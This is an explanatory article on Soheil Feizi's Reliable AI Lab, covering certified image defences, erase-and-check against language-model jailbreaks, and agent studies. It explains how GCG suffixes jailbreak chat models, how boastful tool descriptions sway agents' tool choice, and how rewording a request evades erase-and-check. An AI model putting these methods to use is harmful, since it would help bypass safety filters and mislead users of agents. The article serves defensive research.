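# Soheil Feizi's reliable AI research at the University of Maryland

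## The research group and the problem it studies

Soheil Feizi is a computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Maryland, College Park, where he leads the Reliable AI Lab. The lab studies how machine-learning systems fail, especially when someone tampers with their input. It also studies when a mathematical proof can rule out a failure. Feizi earned his first degree at Sharif University of Technology in 2008 and his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT in 2016. He joined Maryland in 2018 after a postdoc at Stanford, according to the speaker profile *Soheil Feizi* by AI Engineer, a conference organiser.

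Feizi divides the group's research into six themes on his website, *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*. Robustness concerns defences against disturbed inputs, and interpretability concerns what a model has learned and where it stores that knowledge. Provenance concerns whether anyone can tell that a text or image came from an AI. Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. The other two themes are agents, which are language models that use outside tools, and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most current AI products are built on.

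Feizi is usually listed last on the lab's papers, as the head of a group customarily is, and other researchers led the work. Alexander Levine led several of the certified defences for images, and Cassidy Laidlaw led the work on perceptual threat models. Sahil Singla studied the misleading cues that image classifiers pick up. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan led the best-known paper on detecting AI text and later BEAST, a fast attack on language models. Aounon Kumar worked on both image defences and text detection at Maryland, then moved to Harvard, where he led the work on erase-and-check, a defence for language models.

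### Attacks, threat models and certificates

An image classifier receives a small colour photograph of a cat, 32 pixels by 32, as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. An attacker who can inspect the classifier can work out whether slightly raising or lowering each number makes the answer "cat" less likely, and then change them all accordingly. People still see the same cat, but the classifier may now answer "truck". The attack works because the attacker chooses the direction of every change; random noise of the same size would seldom have this effect.

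The doctored photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Whether a classifier can resist such inputs depends on what the attacker may do, since someone free to replace the whole photograph with one of a truck will always get the answer "truck". Researchers therefore fix a *threat model*: a precise statement of which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker can see. For images it usually consists of a distance and a limit on that distance. Write δ for the list of changes to the 3,072 numbers. Two distances are standard:

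- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).

The L-infinity and L2 distances can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose one attack shifts all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. The L-infinity distance is then about 0.03 and the L2 distance about 1.74. If another attack changes only one number, from 0 to 1, both distances equal 1. A threat model with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows only the first attack, while one with an L2 limit of 1 allows only the second. A claim that a classifier is "robust" therefore means little unless it specifies which limit applies.

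An *empirical defence* is one that has withstood the attacks tried on it but has no proof that it works. It may still be vulnerable, because a failed search for adversarial examples may only mean that the search was poor, and attackers can study the finished defence before designing new attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine unproved defences that had just been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradients, which an attacker uses to work out which way to change each number in the input. This made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. The three researchers wrote attacks that got around the spoiled gradients, and these defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

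Episodes like this made proofs attractive, because a proof does not depend on how clever the next attacker is. A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change the model's answer on a given input. For a classifier f, an input x and a limit r, it proves that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ of size at most r, including changes nobody has thought to try.

A certified answer can still be wrong. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything would get a certificate on every photograph, at any limit. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and with a certificate. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and 600 of those have certificates at an L2 limit of 0.5, its certified accuracy at that limit is 60%. If the best known attack leaves 700 of the 1,000 answers correct, the classifier's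 true accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 60% and 70%. Better proofs can raise the lower figure and better attacks can reduce the upper one, so working on both, as Feizi's group does, can narrow the range.

A certificate also covers only the changes included in its threat model. A person would hardly notice if the cat photograph were rotated by a few degrees, but the rotation changes many of the 3,072 numbers by large amounts, which puts the new image far outside any small L2 limit.

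### From images to language models and agents

From about 2019 to 2022 the group worked mainly on image classifiers, and most of its certificates date from then. Some of the image work involved no attacker. In a paper whose abstract appears in *Soheil Feizi*, a profile by TRAILS, a research institute to which Feizi belongs, Singla and Feizi studied whether classifiers that score well on ordinary photographs do so for good reasons. They separated core features, which are part of an object, from spurious ones, which tend to appear beside it, such as fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. Labelling these by hand across a large collection would take too long, so they had people look at the few images that most strongly activated each neuron near a classifier's output and decide whether the neuron responded to the object or its surroundings. The researchers then extended these judgements to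 many more images without further human work. Using the resulting labels, they found that several popular classifiers relied heavily on spurious features, so a model can score well on a standard test and still fail when the background changes.

A later interpretability paper by Neha Kalibhat and colleagues (2023), also among the TRAILS abstracts, described such internal features in words. Their method collects the image crops that most strongly activate a feature, captions them automatically, and keeps the words that the captions share. It then discards words that also fit images that barely activate the feature. Individual features explained less than 20% of what the studied models represented. Groups of features were easier to interpret, which suggests that inspecting one neuron at a time, as in the earlier study, would miss a lot.

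In 2023 the group turned to language models. It first studied whether software can tell AI text from human text, and then studied attacks on prompts. It kept the vocabulary of its earlier work but needed a different measure of distance, because a word can't be changed by 8/255 the way a pixel value can. A threat model for text has to count something else, such as how many words the attacker may add to a prompt.

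By 2025 the group was also studying agents. An agent can call tools such as search engines, databases or booking systems, and act on the results. Each tool has a name, a list of arguments and a description in plain language. Whoever publishes the tool writes that description, and the agent has little other information when choosing which tool to call.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far a publisher could exploit this. For each of 258 test questions that needed a single tool, they offered the model two working copies of that tool with different descriptions. Position alone had a large effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second correctly. The researchers therefore ran every question in both orders.

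The researchers then edited the description of one copy of the tool without changing what the tool did. After they added a single sentence calling it "the most effective function for this purpose" and recommending its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy 78.3% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original. Combining several edits raised the ratio of edited to original use above 11 to 1 for both GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Weaker advertising affected the two models differently. Claiming that the tool was actively maintained produced a ratio of 4.3 to 1 with GPT-4.1 and 1.8 to 1 with Qwen, while naming famous companies or people influenced GPT-4.1's choices but had little effect on Qwen's.

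Because the two copies did the same job, the experiment shows how text affects a model's choice between equivalent tools, but not how often a model would choose a worse tool over a better one. A dishonest publisher would only need the tools to seem equivalent, and could copy a popular tool's interface, add a boastful sentence, and put something harmful behind the interface.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied a failure that can occur without anyone acting dishonestly. An agent should look up a share price again if it last checked an hour ago, but it need not look up the Earth's radius again. To test whether models make this distinction, the researchers assembled 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios and made three versions of each, with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether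 the agent in each version should call a tool or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the judges clearly favored one option.

The score is the average of how often a model called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the models did about that well, as expected, since they had no way to know how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The doubtful cases had been discarded, so disagreement among people cannot explain much of the shortfall. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while further training aimed at the problem helped more. The models tested were available in 2025, and a developer who trains for this skill could probably raise the scores.

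### Public role, funding and RELAI

Feizi testified on AI safety and reliability in 2024 before the US House of Representatives' Bipartisan Task Force on AI, which Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had set up. The task force delivered its report, a set of guiding principles and recommendations, to the two leaders on 17 December 2024 (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, press release, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). Feizi is also a co-investigator at the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which is one of the National Science Foundation (NSF) AI institutes.

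In January 2025 President Biden named Feizi as one of 400 recipients of the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, the US government's highest honour for early-career researchers. Feizi then received a federal grant of $200,000 a year for five years, according to *Feizi Receives $1M Award to Advance the Foundations of Reasoning AI Models* (2025), published by the university's computing institute, UMIACS. He plans to use the grant to help language models recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. He also plans to study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He wants to find systematic weaknesses in those steps, reward models for transparent logic during training, and learn how the steps affect the final decision.

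Public money has paid for much of the lab's research. The University of Maryland's profile *Soheil Feizi* lists grants from the NSF, the Department of Energy, the standards institute NIST and several military research offices, along with awards from Meta, IBM, Amazon, Qualcomm and Capital One. Google added a gift and cloud credits in January 2026. The group studies products made by some of its corporate funders. Meta's Llama, for example, was one of the ten models in the wider tests that Faghih and colleagues ran on tool descriptions.

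Feizi has a more direct commercial interest through RELAI, a company he founded in 2024. He was its chief executive in May 2025 and appeared as its chief scientific officer in 2026. RELAI began with tools for detecting hallucinations, false statements that language models present as fact, and has since moved to agents. It had raised $6.9 million by June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Relai raises $6.9M to enable verifiable and continuous learning for AI agents* (2026).

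RELAI's product addresses a common problem in software, where fixing one fault causes another. The system turns each failure of an agent into a replayable test and traces the failure to a cause, which may lie in the prompt, a tool, the agent's memory or the code. It then looks for the smallest change that fixes the problem, running every candidate against the stored tests from earlier failures and rejecting any that break older behaviour before release. Feizi told SiliconANGLE that one financial services agent's validation score had risen from 39% to 80% and a healthcare agent's from 62% to 96%. These are a vendor's figures for two customers, so they give little idea of what a typical buyer would see.

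RELAI calls this learning "verifiable", but in a weaker sense than in the group's work on certificates. Passing all the stored tests is empirical evidence that an agent works, but it does not prove that the agent will handle its next request correctly.

RELAI's market grows as more people come to believe that agents are unreliable, and some of the group's recent papers provide evidence for that belief. The paper about elapsed time lists Feizi and his co-author Wenxiao Wang under RELAI's name. This commercial interest is a reason for outside researchers to repeat the agent experiments. It matters much less for the image defences and the first results on AI-text detection, which the group published before RELAI existed.

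## Image classifiers: certified defences and perceptual threat models

### Randomized smoothing

Most of the group's certificates for images build on randomized smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues introduced in 2019. The method works with any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

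The vote is stable because the attacker can move the photograph but can't control the noise. After a small L2 change, the cloud of noisy copies around the new photograph still largely overlaps the old cloud, so the share of copies labelled "cat" cannot fall very far. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how far for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer, and p₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change with an L2 size below R can then alter the result of the vote, where

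R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01, R is about 1.16.

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large neural network, so the software estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), this requires running the classifier thousands to tens of thousands of times per image. Estimating p₁ also leaves a chance, usually below 0.1%, that a certificate is false.

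### Voting over strips to defeat patches

A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a lot, and people can see it but still recognise the sign. An L2 limit does not describe this kind of attack. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) therefore uses a threat model in which the attacker can choose any square of m by m pixels in the image and change those pixels in any way.

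Their defence replaces noise with ablation, hiding most of the image and classifying what remains. Their earlier work kept a few pixels chosen independently at random. Keeping the visible pixels together instead makes an attacker's patch less likely to cover any of them. In an image of 8 by 8 pixels with a 3 by 3 patch, four random pixels include at least one from the patch about 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block overlaps it only 25% of the time. Neighbouring pixels also give the classifier more information than scattered ones.

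Vertical strips worked best. The classifier receives one strip of width s, with all pixels outside it marked as hidden, and votes for a class. It repeats this for every strip position, including those that wrap from the right edge to the left, so an image w pixels wide produces w strips.

Suppose the patch covers columns i to i+m−1. A strip touches the patch only if the strip's left edge lies between columns i−s+1 and i+m−1, so m+s−1 strips touch it. The attacker cannot affect the others. In the worst case, all m+s−1 strips switch their votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2(m+s−1). A lead of more than 2(m+s−1) votes therefore survives every possible patch. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so a lead of exactly 2(m+s−1) is enough if the leading class has the lower number.

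For an image 32 pixels wide, with m = 5 and s = 4, the patch touches 8 strips, so the lead must exceed 16:

- A vote of 25 to 7 has a lead of 18 and earns a certificate. The worst patch can only reduce it to 17 to 15.
- A vote of 22 to 10 has a lead of 12 and earns none, because eight switched votes would make it 14 to 18. A patch that switches all eight may not exist, but the proof cannot rule it out.

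The classifier can process all 32 strips, so the count is exact and the certificate holds with certainty. Random ablation needed 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, counting every strip rather than a sample raised certified accuracy by about seven percentage points.

Levine and Feizi compared their defence with the first certified defence against patches, which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues published earlier in 2020. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

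| Test images and patch size | Chiang and colleagues | Strip voting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | no result | 13.9% (44.6%) |

Strip voting nearly doubled the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 but did worse on the digits. Its ImageNet accuracy looks low, but the best defence of the time without a proven guarantee also kept only about 14% accuracy there when Chiang's team attacked it. That defence was much more accurate on unattacked images, at 71%.

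Much of the ImageNet weakness came from the network that processed the strips. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), Salman, Jain and colleagues at MIT kept the same vote but replaced that network with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small tiles. It saves time by skipping hidden tiles, and every visible tile can influence every other from the first layer. With patches covering 2% of the image, the largest model reached 38% certified accuracy on ImageNet. With wider strips, its ordinary accuracy was 73%, against 76% for a standard undefended network. Part of the gain came from better training, since the MIT team also reached 18% certified accuracy with an older type of network. Their fastest version classified 1,024 images in 3.2 seconds, compared with 149.5 seconds for the original method, and still had about 37% certified accuracy.

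*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) extends patch certificates to systems that return several candidate labels instead of one. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) examines defences that detect patches and compares their certificates with the results of real attacks. The gap between the share of images certified and the share that withstood attack was much smaller on ImageNet than on simpler images.

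The same voting also protects against poisoning, in which an attacker adds doctored images to a model's training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi split the training set into k parts, trained a separate classifier on each and let the k classifiers vote. A fixed formula assigns each image to a part based only on its content, so adding or removing one image affects one part and at most one vote. A lead of more than 2r votes therefore survives any r insertions or deletions. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. For at least half the test images, the method certified the correct answer against more than 500 changes on MNIST but only nine on CIFAR-10. More parts would allow more votes, but each classifier would have fewer images to learn from. Kumar's erase-and-check later adapted the idea of classifying partly hidden inputs to language-model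 prompts.

### The limit that dimension puts on smoothing

Noise-based smoothing gives useful L2 certificates, so an obvious next step was to look for noise that would work as well for L-infinity. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that this search faces a hard limit. Their theorem covers the whole family of Lp distances, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 2 gives L2 and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. It applies to any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently and from the same distribution for each of the d numbers in an image. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is at most

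σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × [1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂]

For fixed σ, p₁ and p₂, this ceiling falls as 1/√d for L-infinity.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all d numbers. Independent noise partly cancels out in a sum, so noise of size σ on each number moves the total by only about σ√d. An attacker who raises every number by ε moves the total by dε, so an ε of roughly σ/√d is enough to change the answer. The L-infinity size of this attack is ε and its Lp size is ε·d^(1/p), which gives the exponent in the theorem. A smoothing certificate uses only p₁ and p₂, so it must hold for every classifier with those values, including this one.

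In the earlier example, Gaussian noise certified an L2 radius of 1.16. Dividing this by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, gives the L-infinity radius. That radius is about 5/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 0.8/255 for a standard ImageNet input, which has 150,528. For these probabilities, the theorem's upper bound is about three times as large, so on ImageNet no noise of this kind with the same σ could certify the common limit of 8/255. Adding more noise would raise the bound but also obscure the image.

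Kumar and colleagues showed that ordinary Gaussian noise is close to the best choice for large p. Their theorem limits what this kind of proof can certify, but a particular network may resist larger attacks. The theorem also does not apply to strip voting, which hides pixels instead of adding independent noise to each.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related ceiling on the L2 radius, which Wu and colleagues proved in 2021. The ceiling scales as the typical length of the whole noise vector divided by √d. If the noise on each pixel stays fixed, this length grows as √d, so the result is consistent with the constant L2 radius of Gaussian smoothing. Xia and colleagues split each image into two smaller, non-overlapping images, smoothed them separately and added up the probabilities. This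 improved both accuracy and certified L2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The L-infinity theorem still applies, however, and the new L2 ceiling has a better constant but falls at the same rate, because two equal halves still have d/2 numbers each.

### Smoothing research in 2026

Recent work has looked at computing time, new uses and mistakes in applying the proofs. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then lowers its predictions to keep them conservative. One run of this network replaces thousands of runs on noisy copies of an image, which makes the extra training worthwhile when someone needs to certify one model's predictions on many images. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how much a network's output can change when its input changes, and scales this approach to models with billions of parameters. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based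 Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) extends smoothing beyond images to language models that look for attacks in network traffic.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, found an error that can make certificates false. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure, then count votes among the rest. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten and the classifier labels 90% of the rest "cat". The standard formula needs the share of all copies that were kept and labelled "cat", which is 9%, but someone might enter 90%. In one of their worked examples, this mistake gives a certified radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. For a published confidence filter, they also found label changes inside the radii computed this way. Counting the discarded copies in the total restores a valid certificate.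 Levine and Feizi's classifier may also abstain on some strips, but their proof compares raw vote counts, so it does not have this problem.

### Measuring attacks by how they look

A warped or recoloured photograph, like the slightly rotated cat photograph, can look almost unchanged and still lie far outside a small L2 or L-infinity limit. Warping moves edges, so a black pixel may become white, and recolouring can change nearly every pixel value.

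Defences trained on one kind of attack often fail on others. The standard method, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that training against larger L-infinity attacks could make a model less robust to other attacks. Raising the training limit from 4 to 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale increased the model's L-infinity score from 72 to 88 but reduced its average score on six other attacks from 42 to 32.

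Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed limiting the attacker by how different two images look. No formula gives that directly, so they used LPIPS, a distance that Richard Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2018. It works in three steps:

1. Run both images through a trained image network and record the activations, the intermediate numbers in each layer.
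2. Rescale the activations so that neither strong signals nor large layers dominate, and join them into one long list, φ(x).
3. Take the straight-line distance between the two lists, d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Their *neural perceptual threat model* allows every altered image within a chosen LPIPS distance ε of the original. It leaves out visible stickers, so it complements the patch certificates.

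To find attacks inside this limit, they developed the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and applies a penalty if the image's LPIPS distance from the original exceeds ε. Perceptual adversarial training, an empirical defence, runs a faster version of LPA on each training image and trains the classifier to label the resulting image correctly. The network that measures the distance can be a separate one, such as AlexNet, or the classifier itself.

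The researchers checked LPIPS against the judgements of online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, participants called them different 4.1% of the time. Across the attacks and strengths tested, average LPIPS distance, computed using AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a change. Because the correlation compares averages for whole attacks, it is weaker evidence that LPIPS is right about any single image.

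They then compared nine trained models on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The table shows the percentage of images that four of them classified correctly. The perceptual model in the table used the classifier itself to measure distance. In the "All five" column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the previous five columns. One of those attacks alters the image in JPEG's compressed form.

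| Training | No attack | Warping | Recolouring | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet it did more than twice as well against all five as the next best method. However, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and L-infinity training still did better against L-infinity attacks. The last column shows a more serious weakness. LPA stays within the threat model that perceptual training targets and still reduced accuracy to 2.4%, so the method did not solve the problem it was designed for.

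### Criticism and independent tests

LPIPS is computed with a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed each pixel value in ImageNet-100 images by at most 0.05. For nearly all the images, this raised the LPIPS distance above 0.5, which they took as the point at which people can see a difference. The images look almost unchanged, but a limit on LPIPS distance would exclude them, so perceptual training would not prepare a classifier for them.

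The researchers used adversarial training to make the metric more robust, called the result R-LPIPS, and used it to limit how much new versions of the perceptual attacks could change an image. On CIFAR-10, these attacks reduced the accuracy of perceptually trained classifiers to between 0 and 4.3%, compared with between 2.1% and 26.6% under the original attacks.

Part of that drop may come from a looser limit. Both sets of attacks used a bound of 0.5, but R-LPIPS gave the same altered pictures much smaller values than LPIPS did, so 0.5 on its scale may allow larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues published sample images and described the changes as invisible, which is weaker evidence than a study with participants. Their demonstration that LPIPS can be fooled doesn't depend on this comparison. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower LPIPS value as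 evidence of less measured distortion, but not that people can't see the change.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) was a broader test, running 16 defences on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It scored each defence's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a small model trained specifically against that attack. Perceptual training ranked sixth on average and second in the worst case, where it scored just 3.04. All 16 defences did worse than random guessing under their worst attack. Because the scoring allows for how hard each attack is, the low score cannot be explained by attacks that no model could resist.

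Perceptual training performed best against the same kind of warping attack that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, which supports their claim that it generalises to attacks not used in training. It was weak against elastic attacks, which distort the image more smoothly. Longer training raised the model's average score but made it more vulnerable to these attacks.

The defence that ranked first in the worst case, with 3.30, also used perceptual training, along with a method from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) that penalises a classifier when two altered copies of the same image produce very different internal features. *Position* (2024), a review of defences against unforeseen attacks, reports that strengthening this penalty also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and suggests using generative models to learn what realistic attacks look like. *Disentangling Safe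 and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes a distance that depends on the task instead of on human vision. It uses the training data to estimate the boundaries between classes, and measures a change by both its size and its direction relative to those boundaries.

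## Language-model prompts: the erase-and-check defence and the BEAST attack

Some jailbreaks work by adding text to a request that a chat model would normally refuse. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for such text with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The strings it produces look like nonsense, and a single string can work on many requests and several models.

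People can spot such a string at once, but the attacker doesn't need to hide it. A defence therefore can't assume, as many image defences do, that the change is hard to notice. It can still limit how much text the attacker adds, measured in tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process).

### How erase-and-check works

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a certified defence around such a limit, with Feizi as a co-author. The defence needs a safety filter, which is a classifier that labels a prompt harmful or safe, and a number d, the most tokens it will erase. Against text added at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

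1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest. Do the same with the last two tokens erased, then the last three, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose an attacker adds six nonsense tokens to a harmful request and d is 10. The version with those six tokens erased is the original request. If the filter recognises it as harmful, the defence flags the attacked prompt, whatever the six tokens were.

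This argument is the whole proof. Let P be the harmful request, α the added text and |α| its length in tokens. Write F for the filter and E for erase-and-check, each giving 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". Whenever |α| ≤ d, one of the versions equals P, so

E(P + α) ≥ F(P)

Averaging both sides over a set of harmful requests shows that the filter's accuracy on unattacked requests is a lower bound on the defence's accuracy under attack. Researchers can therefore measure certified accuracy without running any attacks. The result also holds for a randomised filter if the probability that it labels a request "harmful" replaces the 1 or 0.

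Erase-and-check needs only one flag to label a prompt harmful, whereas strip voting for images needs a clear majority. Users have little reason to disguise a harmless prompt as a harmful one, so Kumar and colleagues could use this weaker requirement and prove only that harmful prompts stay flagged. They calculated that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could never certify more than d/2 added tokens.

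However, the single-flag rule also flags harmless prompts that begin with a request the filter recognises as harmful. If the filter flags "Explain how burglars pick locks", the defence must also flag "Explain how burglars pick locks so that I can choose a better one", provided the ending is no longer than d tokens.

### The cost of three threat models

An attacker may also put the added text somewhere other than the end. Kumar and colleagues covered two broader threat models by erasing more combinations of tokens. The proof stays the same because one of the erased versions always equals the original request, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. The table gives this number for an attacked prompt of 50 tokens.

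| What the attacker may add | Limit d | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text at the end | 20 | 21 |
| One block of text anywhere | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Separate tokens scattered anywhere | 3 | 20,876 |

For text added at the end, the filter checks the full prompt and 20 shortened versions. For a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 50-token prompt, it checks 811 distinct versions, including the full prompt. For scattered tokens, it must check every way of erasing up to three of the 50, which gives 20,876 versions. Raising that limit to 20 would require more than 100 trillion checks. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, but they included this case to prepare for future ones.

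### Results on harmful and safe prompts

The researchers tried two filters. One was Llama 2, a general-purpose chat model, which they told to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 such requests. Llama 2 recognised 92% of them, and DistilBERT recognised all 120 that the researchers had held back from its training and tuning.

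These percentages are also the certified accuracies, which are the same for every d and all three threat models. A filter that flagged every prompt would score 100%, so the percentages are useful only alongside the results on safe prompts. With d = 20 and the threat model in which text is added at the end, the defence passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

Checking more versions gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when the defence checked for blocks anywhere in the prompt, and the researchers tested only up to d = 12. DistilBERT lost less accuracy, probably because its training included shortened safe prompts labelled as safe. At d = 30, it still passed 98.3% of safe prompts and took 0.30 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor (GPU).

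That speed depends on short prompts. The safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens, and a 14-token prompt contains only 105 blocks, 95 of them no longer than ten tokens. Raising d from 10 to 30 therefore added almost no work, but it would add much more for a prompt of several hundred tokens. With scattered tokens, even these short prompts took 4.59 seconds at d = 4 and 28.11 seconds at d = 6.

The safe and harmful test prompts were also easy to tell apart. ChatGPT wrote the safe ones, on subjects such as Marie Curie and solar energy, while the harmful ones, from AdvBench, are open requests for help with crimes. DistilBERT was trained on 400 requests from the same collection as its test set, so its perfect score may not carry over to requests written in a different style. Even for similar requests, 120 correct answers out of 120 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%.

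### Faster variants without the proof

Kumar and colleagues also designed three faster variants. These are empirical defences, because they may never check the version that equals the original request.

- RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened prompts.
- GreedyEC repeatedly erases whichever single token most increases the filter's "harmful" score.
- GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to erase.

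The researchers tested RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC against a version of GCG adapted to fool the DistilBERT filter. With 20 added tokens, this attack got every harmful prompt past the filter when it was used alone. RandEC detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts while checking 30% of the shortened versions. GreedyEC detected more than 94% after nine rounds, and GradEC detected 76% after 100. RandEC took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt and GreedyEC less than 0.06.

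When an attacker adds 20 tokens and d is 20, only one shortened version is the original request, and RandEC's 30% sample includes it 30% of the time. Most detections must therefore have come from versions that still contained part of the added text. The attack targeted the filter, not RandEC as a whole. RandEC has no proof against stronger attacks, and an attacker who found text that still fooled the filter after partial erasure could push detection down towards 30%.

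### Independent tests and criticism

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested erase-and-check in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, using d = 20 and Llama Guard as a ready-made safety filter. They collected prompts that had broken four undefended models and retried them with each defence in place. They called erase-and-check the most solid of the defences in their main comparison. The strongest attack succeeded 78% to 93% of the time without a defence and 8% to 25% of the time with erase-and-check. This attack uses a handwritten template as well as a computer-generated ending, so its additions probably exceeded 20 tokens.

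On the open model Vicuna, erase-and-check reduced GCG's success rate from 80% to 17%, but two other defences reduced it further, to 3% and 4%. If the added text was no longer than 20 tokens, the proof applied, and each remaining success was a request that Llama Guard would have missed even without the added text. The weakness would then be in Llama Guard, whose own errors the proof does not rule out.

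Chao and colleagues also tested the defences on 100 harmless requests about the same subjects as their harmful ones, a harder test than questions about Marie Curie. None of the defences substantially increased refusals on the two models they checked, which suggests that false alarms like the lock-picking example are uncommon. However, they did not tailor their attacks to the defences, and warned that tailored attacks might succeed more often.

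Rewording is a more basic problem because the proof requires the original request to appear intact inside the attacked prompt. If the attacker rewrites the request as a scene in a story, erasing parts of the prompt will not recover it. The defence then depends, just as it would without erasing, on whether the filter recognises the new wording.

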